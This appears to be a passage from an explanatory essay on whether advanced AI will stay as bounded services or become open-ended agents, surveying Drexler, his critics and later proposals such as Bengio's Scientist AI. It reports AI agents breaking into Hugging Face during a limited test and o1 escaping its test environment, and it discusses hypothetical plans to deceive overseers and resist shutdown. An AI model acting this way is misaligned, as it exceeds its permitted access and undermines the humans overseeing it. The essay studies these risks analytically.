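Drexler does not claim that the model guarantees safety. He writes that "there is no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it. Services could also help criminals, produce addictive applications or interact in ways that make the whole system behave like an agent. His main forecast is that superhuman services will come, or easily could come, before superhuman general agents, and that people could use the services to prepare defences.

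### Objections from Ngo, Shah and Dai

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that the model would hold for more advanced systems. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

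Some tasks are also hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments. He accepted that an AGI might have internal parts, as a brain does, but he objected to requiring parts whose roles people specify or understand, because training usually finds better arrangements than people can design. Combining services would also be more efficient if many of them needed the same mental faculties.

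Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about performance in a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). Shah noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, which learn the whole path from input to output, had overtaken systems built from hand-designed stages. Shah expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but expected a unified agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

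Two years later he described this as a moving boundary. With enough data, computing power and model capacity, an integrated system will do better than an assembled one on the kind of task it was trained for, but harder tasks require more of all three. Assembled systems therefore handle the hardest tasks of the day until integrated ones replace them, and by then people have found harder tasks.

Drexler replied that a broad range of abilities is not one task. In his talk he asked what reward could train a single system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis. He argued to Shah that such fields have few direct connections, and that whatever integrates them inside one large system could also connect separate services. Shah thought the connections looked sparse because human minds are limited. He added that closer integration would make services harder to inspect, which would remove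 much of their safety advantage.

One example in Drexler's report supports both sides. A 2017 translation system had thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected a few of them for each fragment of text. The experts developed different specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. This supports Drexler's claim that specialisation is useful. But the specialities developed inside one trained system, as Ngo would expect, and people had not chosen them as points of control.

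The next objection was that people could assemble services into an agent. Shah had suggested splitting a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he thought the combination would not seek power or resources. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked why being bounded would stop a service from writing a dangerous plan. A service told to cure cancer might still propose deceiving anyone likely to interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry to build an agent could send the plans straight to a machine.

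Shah conceded the point. The dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, but he thought they would be easier to find and correct there. A person could read the plan and reject it. Dai answered that someone in a hurry could remove that check and send the plans straight to a machine.

Dai also asked why, if superhuman services were available, nobody would immediately use them to build an agent. Drexler had written that AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. Dai found reasons in the report to think that agents would not come before services, but little to show that they would come much later. Shah agreed that this was a crucial question and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

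Ngo thought an agent was most likely to emerge in the coordinating service. To combine other services on unfamiliar tasks, this service would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complex plans. Efficiency would give companies a reason to remove people from the process. A chief executive who could no longer improve on the AI's advice might hand control to a system with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

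Drexler's strongest claim, that a system can have superhuman ability without lasting goals, holds up against these criticisms. His prediction that people will keep systems free of such goals is weaker. The critics showed that limiting each part of a system does not necessarily limit the whole, especially if one part writes long plans and another carries them out without review.

### How general language models changed the forecast

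In a 2019 report, Drexler wrote that generality in AI was "a challenge, not a default". He noted that networks for recognising faces, classifying images and playing Go were different, and that it would be surprising if one design were best for Go, faces and translation. A month later, OpenAI released its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. Its successors could use a single network to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

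In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now wrote that language models had weakened that argument significantly but not decisively. He also took them as evidence that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and he considered it likely that they would be developed.

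Drexler still thought the abstract model fitted events well. General models had learned a great deal about the world from text, without having to act in it, and their generality made it easier for developers to adapt them to particular jobs with extra training or written instructions. But he was not reassured about safety. A language model can play many characters, including an AI with plans for world conquest, so it can act as if it had fixed goals even though it has none.

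*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared a specialised system with general ones. To build the specialised system, the researchers gave a version of the general model o1 extra training in programming. They also wrote a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The strategy had the system produce many candidate programs and choose which to submit. The system competed live and finished in the 49th percentile. It reached a gold-medal score only when the researchers relaxed the limit on submissions. A later general model, o3, reached gold on the same problems within the normal limit and without that strategy.

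The result favours Shah's moving boundary, since specialisation helped until a better general model made it unnecessary. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because the newer model had also had more training, and it does not show how well a specialised version of o3 would have done. A company with one narrow task may also prefer a small model that is cheaper to run. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to Drexler's later essays, lists as one of their themes the possibility that coordinated small models will beat large ones on narrow tasks. On this view, superintelligence might arrive sooner but be safer.

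Drexler's case depends less on the number of models than on how people run them. A company can run one general model as thousands of separate instances. In a software project, one instance might plan the work, another fix a fault and a third test the repair. Each starts with its instructions and the files it receives, and can stop when it delivers its result. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout. This is close to the division of labour Drexler described, except that he expected many networks rather than one network in many roles.

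Drexler relied on independent services to criticise each other's proposals, but copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would weaken this protection. He argued in 2023 that developers could make instances differ through training and instructions, and that memory and communication between them were optional. But developers often have reason to include memory and communication, because long projects go better when each instance can build on earlier work. A series of short jobs with shared notes can then pursue one aim for as long as a single long-running agent.

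A bounded assignment does not guarantee bounded behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that gave them a limited task. Drexler's definition also requires bounded resources, and the attack shows why someone has to enforce that limit from outside the model.

Like Pinker, Drexler thinks people misjudge AI because they compare it with evolved minds. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he points out that every intelligence people had known before AI came from biological evolution, and that this shaped their intuitions about intelligence.

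He nevertheless expected in 2023 the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions, coordinate other models and come to act much like general agents that share their users' aims. Although a customer might notice no difference between such a service and a single unified agent, he thought the service would still be safer because people could inspect, monitor and replace its parts.

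## The view that general ability leads to open-ended agents

Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it. Other writers go further and argue that tools and bounded services can only be temporary, because the pressures towards agency increase as AI becomes more capable. The agents they have in mind pursue an aim over a long period, choose their own intermediate goals and do not stop at the end of a set task. These writers base their arguments on competition between companies, the usefulness of planning, the effects of training on hard problems and the nature of animal intelligence. Some of these arguments do not extend to open-ended aims.

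### The competitive advantage of agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen expects agents to displace tools. He argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that they become more capable because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments.

The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up nearly all the time. Suppose a share-trading program and its human supervisor each take one second per decision. No improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast while the supervisor remains. Removing the supervisor would double the speed at first, but if engineers had already cut the program's time to a tenth of a second, it would make decisions eleven times as fast, because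 each would take 0.1 seconds instead of 1.1. Keeping a person involved therefore slows decisions by a larger factor as the program improves.

People can also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", each player is a person working with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the person picked one. According to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

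Branwen also argues that a tool is usually a substitute for what its user wants. A driver wants to arrive, and a list of routes is only a step towards that. YouTube once chose videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which took account of how each recommendation affected later viewing. The lead researcher called the switch the site's largest single-launch improvement in two years. Branwen doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is still one, because drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the result and adjusts the product.

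Amdahl's law matters most where human time is a large part of the total. A safety board that takes a week to approve a three-year drug trial adds less than 1% to the time, and faster software will not make patients respond sooner. Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the use of agents, though he thinks the pressure to use them will always be there. Companies can also stop approving every action while keeping other limits, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A trading program can act in microseconds under a fixed cap on losses and still only trade. Branwen's economic claim is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will approve each step of fast work, but a weak reason to expect open-ended aims.

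### Choosing what to learn

Branwen considers his claim about intelligence more important. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can act when acting helps and otherwise work as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from what it learns by exploring.

Choosing which data to collect can save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to have an effect, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random would take about a thousand tests. A program that picks its own doses can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. In simple problems like this, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

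Some knowledge is hard to get without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from them would have nothing to copy. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It then played against itself, reached positions that had never appeared in human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Branwen sees the same advantage in letting a system make choices about its own computation, such as which parts of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem.

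The weakness of this argument is that it defines action very broadly. Deciding which part of a photograph to examine is an action in Branwen's sense, but it doesn't require access to outside resources such as a bank account. Drexler's services could make all such choices within a bounded job. Branwen answers that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, and that a system can do more if it controls more of the layers between them. He is probably right about laboratory science, where new knowledge has to come from experiments. But language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting text that people had already written. Branwen treats even this as partial support, because the text records what human agents do and a model trained on it learns to imitate them.

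He also acknowledges that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and can require far more computing power. His proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company has to choose between real products, and an agent that has not learned when to hold back can do damage that a tool cannot.

### Why planning may be hard to leave out

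Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, based on a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo also qualifies, although its model of the world covers only the board, but a language model that only writes a business plan on request does not. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with planners that also have strategic awareness, meaning that they understand the effects of gaining more computing power or preventing their own shutdown about as well as people do.

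He first gives reasons to expect AI without these properties. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require them, and specialised systems may need them less. The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked them. Developers might also avoid them because of the danger, or because a system with them might deserve moral concern.

In favor of this view, Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Selling a product or running an experiment means acting in complicated, unfamiliar surroundings with few chances for trial and error, so it helps a great deal to predict the results of each option before choosing one. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned what evidence to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

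Available techniques could also lead developers to build general agents. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one general planner that learns new tasks quickly, even if other designs would work. Carlsmith compares this to a market in which the cheapest tables are flammable, so manufacturers have an incentive to make them even though nobody wants a flammable table. Planning could also arise as a by-product of training. A network trained only to predict text might learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not be able to tell.

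Carlsmith himself raises the best objection. He thinks people have often been wrong to claim that AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. The driverless cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected driving to require it. Perhaps collections of specialised systems will handle most of the tasks that seem to require a planner.

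Carlsmith replies that people may deliberately combine such systems into a planner. To replace a chief executive, for example, a company could use one system to propose plans and another to forecast earnings. A third would predict whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the plan into jobs. Only the combination would pursue the company's earnings. People could keep some of these roles, though Carlsmith expects demands for speed to push people out of them.

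This does not fully answer the objection, since it assumes that someone wants the combined planner. Later products support that assumption. Today's coding agents make plans, carry them out and revise them, and companies built them because customers found them useful. But these agents usually work on an assigned task, which Carlsmith's definition allows because it does not require objectives to be long-term, constant or open-ended.

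He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build strategically aware planners with advanced abilities, if they became possible and affordable by 2070. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness turns out not to be very useful. He put the chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by then at 65%, which makes 52% for both together. After allowing for several further steps, including whether people could correct dangerous systems, he put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%, but he gave no new figure for the incentives. He described all these numbers as subjective and unstable.

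### Persistence as a result of training

Carlsmith's by-product argument is central to the case Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent, whether or not its developers want an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour. According to *Resources for Chapter 3* on the If Anyone Builds It website, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. It need not feel anything. A Lawfare review quotes the book's example of Stockfish, a chess engine that defends its pieces and lays traps, and so behaves as if it wants to win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

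*The Road to Wanting* explains how this could happen, with examples from simple mechanisms and animals. A thermostat with its thermometer stuck at a low reading will run the heating forever. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that dragged a cricket to her burrow and went inside to inspect it. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a beaver can go further by noticing a leak, imagining the effect of more twigs and trying different ones if the first batch breaks.

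More flexible behaviour works in more situations. A driver who memorised a list of turns is lost when a road closes, but one who learned the street map can find another way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution rewarded even small amounts of planning, and that training will do the same as AI companies set their systems harder problems. They write in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that a few drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, with little initiative from the AI. But they think curing ageing would require a system that doggedly worked out what it needed to know and designed its own experiments.

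Soares had made the connection more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argues that long projects run into unexpected obstacles, and a system that abandoned its goal at each one would never finish. He therefore regards being able to complete long tasks and wanting things as almost the same thing. He adds that the system's goal may differ from the one its developer chose. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who left descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and friendship, and they invented birth control.

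Some evidence links success at long tasks to adaptability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so this doesn't show that adaptability causes the success. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a fault in the test. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not specifically to hack.

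### Does the model want anything, or only the prompt?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most important objection in the discussion of Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argued that a system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. Its user can change what it "wants" by typing a new prompt that asks about Y instead. Christiano thought Soares was switching between two meanings of "wanting". In one sense, any system that completes a long task wants to complete it. The danger comes from a different kind of wanting, which people cannot redirect and which leads the system to undermine their tests.

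One participant replied with an earlier comment by Soares, who argued that a long plan can't be separated from the reasoning that produces it. If each of twenty experiments in a row could have ten results, a complete plan would have to cover 10^20 sequences of results. A chess program can't list all its moves at the start of the game for the same reason. Something has to keep reasoning as the results come in, and developers must make that reasoner safe.

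Another commenter answered that people could consult the system again at each step. On a six-month project, a person might rate each hour of its work by how much it seemed to help. This training would reward actions that looked good to the person, and might never produce a system with a six-month aim of its own. Companies already complete long projects with employees who care mostly about their own part. The commenter accepted that such a system might perform worse, but thought nobody had shown that it would perform much worse.

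A defender of Soares then accepted that a system whose aims people could see and change would be much safer. He still said it wanted things, and treated human control over its aims as a separate question. That concession removes much of the disagreement and weakens the case against bounded AI, since a persistent system can remain bounded if it persists only until the task ends.

Coding agents that work for hours fit both descriptions. They look for another route when one fails, as Soares would expect, and a user can give them an unrelated job right afterwards, as Christiano would expect. But the Hugging Face attack showed that an assigned aim can lead a system to ignore its boundaries. One commenter who sided with Christiano said the reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people. Developers have since relied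 much more on reinforcement learning, which makes Soares's argument stronger than it was in 2023.

*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* considers whether developers could train this persistence away, so that an AI would stop when no one is using it, as a screwdriver does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that passivity conflicts with usefulness. They add that many people who seem lazy become ambitious in a board game, so a system might seem passive only because it lacks good opportunities. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they argue that competition would discourage companies from selling a lazy AI. But developers don't have to make an AI lazy to make it stop, just as a good builder can work hard and still go home when the house is finished. The difficult part is specifying what counts as "finished" for a task such as curing a disease.

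### The tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, offered a much shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI itself is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by recommending that the software be copied into another program, or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

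One reader replied that a tool told to do a finite job "and stop" would not create an agent that carried on, just as Google Maps does not send a driver to Timbuktu when asked for Tunbridge Wells. The response was that making the tool stop after it suggests a plan does not limit what the plan contains. Another reader compared the problem to earthquakes, which engineers deal with by designing stronger bridges. Designers could instruct a tool never to include itself in its plans, but they would also have to exclude copies of the tool and less obvious arrangements.

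Armstrong's argument requires a tool that understands its own usefulness, a way of scoring plans that ignores the danger, and a person willing to carry the plan out. He described a toy example and left open how far it applied to real systems. Willing people have proved easy to find, since companies turned chatbots into agents without an AI suggesting it.

### The argument from living things

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that researchers should understand general intelligence through the only examples that exist, animals and especially humans. He distinguishes safety attributes, which include obedience, reliability, honesty, transparency and a tendency to help others, from performance attributes, which an agent needs to cope with an unpredictable world. He lists thirteen performance attributes and says that even a robot waiter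 or nursing-home attendant would need them all.

That claim is easy to test against the ordinary work of a restaurant.

| P-attribute | What a robot waiter would need | Needs all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | To serve tables without approval for each step | Yes |
| Self-motivation, with goals of its own | To choose small steps, such as fetching a clean glass | No |
| Creativity | To improvise when a large party arrives | Partly |
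| Imagination | To foresee that a child may run into its path | Partly |
| Introspection | To recognise when it should ask for help | Partly |
| Versatility across many fields | To talk, carry plates and take payment | Partly |
| Perceptual breadth | To follow speech, movement and spills | Yes |
| Cognitive depth | To understand allergies, courses and complaints | Partly |
| Cognitive control | To decide which table comes first | Partly |
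| Cognitive agility | To change plans when the fish runs out | Yes |
| Behavioural flexibility | To find a way round a blocked aisle | Yes |
| Abilities that humans lack | Nothing, since human waiters manage without them | No |
| Open-ended lifelong learning | To receive new menus and tested updates | No |

These verdicts are rough, but the claim fails on at least three attributes. Minai says that a robot without the full set would make bad choices and require constant instruction. But a robot waiter could occasionally fetch the manager, as human waiters do, without needing constant instruction. The nursing home is a better example for him, because a resident may start to choke when nobody else is near, though human attendants also call a nurse when they need one. His argument is strongest for a machine meant to serve the whole range of human needs, which no single job covers.

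Minai next argues that P-attributes conflict with S-attributes. An agent that can imagine possibilities and form its own plans can also deceive and disobey. If it keeps learning for years, experience may wear away the good behaviour its makers gave it, and their original tests would then no longer predict how it behaves. He concludes that people can hope only for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and that they should expect no more of an AI than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

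A system that can disobey may not be inclined to, as Minai's own comparison with well-behaved people implies. Engineers ordinarily need evidence that failures will be rare enough, not that they will never happen. Minai's argument therefore depends heavily on lifelong learning, because a system that keeps changing may soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Drexler's fixed, tested versions would avoid much of this problem but would be somewhat less useful, and an agent that keeps notes can still change its behaviour between versions.

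Minai also defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its surroundings on its own behalf. Under that definition, a system that did every human job would not count as generally intelligent unless it also acted on its own behalf. This builds part of his conclusion into the definition, and an engineer who wants only the work done has no reason to adopt it.

### What kind of agent, and what could stop it

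Only Minai expects minds modeled on an animal's. He thinks any generally intelligent agent will need a drive for self-preservation, from which others such as risk avoidance and dominance-seeking will grow. But he fears that agents with different bodies and senses would be alien to people, so he wants designers to copy animals more closely. He would teach such agents values in stages from the beginning, much as children learn them.

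Branwen's agents need only a way of learning which actions work. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one, however it thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares regard humans' particular emotions as accidents of evolution that AI is unlikely to share. They note that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, needed no passion for chess.

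They also disagree about what could keep AI bounded. If competition favors agents, as Branwen's economic argument holds, a rule that applied to every competitor could in principle hold agents back. If training itself produces persistence, a ban on selling agents would not be enough, because a company might create one while trying to train an adviser. Minai considers off switches futile for the many small, independent agents he expects, and says people must either live with the risk or hope that such AI never arrives.

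A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between being able to do long tasks and wanting things, but still saw ways to avoid disaster. An AI might want to finish a project and also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough to stay honest even when that interferes with the project. People could also decide not to build systems that carry out long projects alone, despite the economic pressure to build them.

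## The view that AI will stay limited only if people choose to limit it

Some writers accept that companies can build open-ended agents and probably will if nobody stops them, but think people could still choose not to build them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this position in *What Can We Do?*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He thought artificial agents could in principle become as autonomous as any person. But he saw no need for them, since the world already has plenty of people, and argued for intelligent tools instead.

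Dennett worried mainly about responsibility. People keep their promises partly because they have something to lose. Prison would hardly trouble an artificial agent, and dismantling it would not kill it if its software survived, so nobody could hold it to a contract. Dennett wanted the law to distinguish tools from colleagues. He proposed licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and expected insurers to press the makers to look for weaknesses and disclose them. He did not say when a very capable tool would become a colleague.

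### Any two of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes drawing that line according to an AI system's autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks systems that are high in all three are dangerous, because that combination makes humans so effective and would let AI replace them outright. A system with two of the three can still be a tool, provided its makers keep it as controllable as its abilities require.

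Three real systems show the possible pairs.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo driverless car | High | Low: it only drives | High, at driving |
| ChatGPT, when it only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Auto-GPT (2023) | High | High | Low: it often went round in circles |

Auto-GPT was a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop on any goal a user typed in. It was fairly harmless because it seldom finished anything difficult. Later coding agents use much the same kind of loop with better models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a project in which AI helped translate 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. This became possible because the models improved, and nobody had to decide to cross Aguirre's line. Low autonomy is also easy to undo,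 because a customer can run a chatbot's model in a loop. Narrowness is harder to undo, because running a driving system in a loop will not enable it to write software.

Aguirre wants governments to enforce this limit. They would measure and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm they cause even if they were not careless. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out. Developers would also have to prove that the most dangerous systems were safe before developing them. Aguirre does not rule out more independent AI for ever, but he wants humanity to make that choice deliberately, once it knows how to develop such systems safely.

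In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose AI systems that develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. They class systems that develop their own objectives as level 3. Level 1 systems achieve objectives that people set, and level 2 systems also adapt to changes around them. They argue that AI picks up human faults such as bias and deception from its training data, and that a person must be able to step in because some of these faults may appear only after release. They also cite an analysis by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy.

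A coding agent that revises its plan to complete an assigned job would be at level 2, so this rule would permit most of today's agents. But Adewumi and colleagues also consider level 2 weapons without oversight an existential threat. So on their account, the danger depends on what a system can damage as well as who chose its goal.

### An AI that predicts and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants developers to train AI differently. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, he attributes that year's incidents to models imitating text written by people pursuing goals, and to reinforcement learning, which then favours whatever actions achieve the goals set in training. He writes that this outcome "is not inevitable".

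Bengio's alternative is called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions are open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but unable to change anything. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, no goals and few ways to act.

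The 2025 design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's new drug will damage the liver. One theory, with a probability of 20%, is that the patient breaks the drug down unusually slowly, which would make damage 70% likely. Otherwise the chance of damage is 5%. The overall chance of damage is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. The system reports this number with the theories behind it, and the doctor decides what to do.

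Ordinary language models do not reliably reason this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that earlier research found their probability judgements break simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to one.

Training should keep the system free of goals, because developers score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone acts on its answers. This addresses Yudkowsky's example of the self-fulfilling medical forecast, which would gain nothing in training by making itself come true, since the patient's outcome would not affect the score. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. An election forecast made this way would leave out its own effect on voters.

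They argue that scientific discovery does not require an agent either. An experiment is worth doing if two theories predict different results from it, and a system that only calculates probabilities can identify such experiments. People or separate software would then run them.

### The safety case from LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present its main theoretical result so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They change the training text so that a sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off" becomes a record that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date. The model then has to explain why someone would write the sentence, so it has less reason to imitate it.

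One component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities. Another, the Explainer, suggests facts that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is. Separate code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would increase the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

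probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group possible Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

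These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10^20. But mistakes are often related. A single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could produce all 20, and R would then be much larger. They also expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, which is plausible but needs testing.

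They also say the proof does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of one. The software to relabel the training text is not finished yet, and they specify only what it must achieve.

LawZero is still small but has government support. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The money is for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). The first is meant to be a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions by other companies'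 AI agents and blocks those that seem too dangerous, so replacing agents is a more distant aim than making them safer.

### Limits from a company and from Congress

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build superintelligence with limits. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he described very advanced systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and rejected unbounded AI with a high degree of autonomy. A diagnostic system of the kind he described could far outperform doctors without being able to run a company.

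In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by getting round the rules. For example, an agent without permission to open a database would have to report that it could not finish, even if it had found a colleague's password. OpenAI's agents did roughly the opposite when they broke into Hugging Face. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft and wants a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

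Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter limit in the same month. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Any ban meant to take effect before superintelligence exists will have this problem, because it has to name earlier abilities, which useful products may already have. Reason also reported that Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

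The proposals differ greatly in what they would still allow.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What it would still allow | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's scheme | Computing power, and systems high in all three properties | Powerful tools that lack one of the three | Governments, with help from chip makers |
| Scientist AI | The model's goals and its ways of acting | Superhuman knowledge and prediction | The developer |
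| Humanist superintelligence | Autonomy and, to some extent, generality | Superhuman ability in particular fields | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's draft code | What a model may do to finish a task | Capable agents that give way to people | Microsoft, for its own models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability itself | AI without the listed traits | The US government |

### Turning a predictor into an agent

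People can turn a good predictor into an agent with very little work. A user could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe this loop in the 2025 paper and warn that someone might use it for military or commercial purposes.

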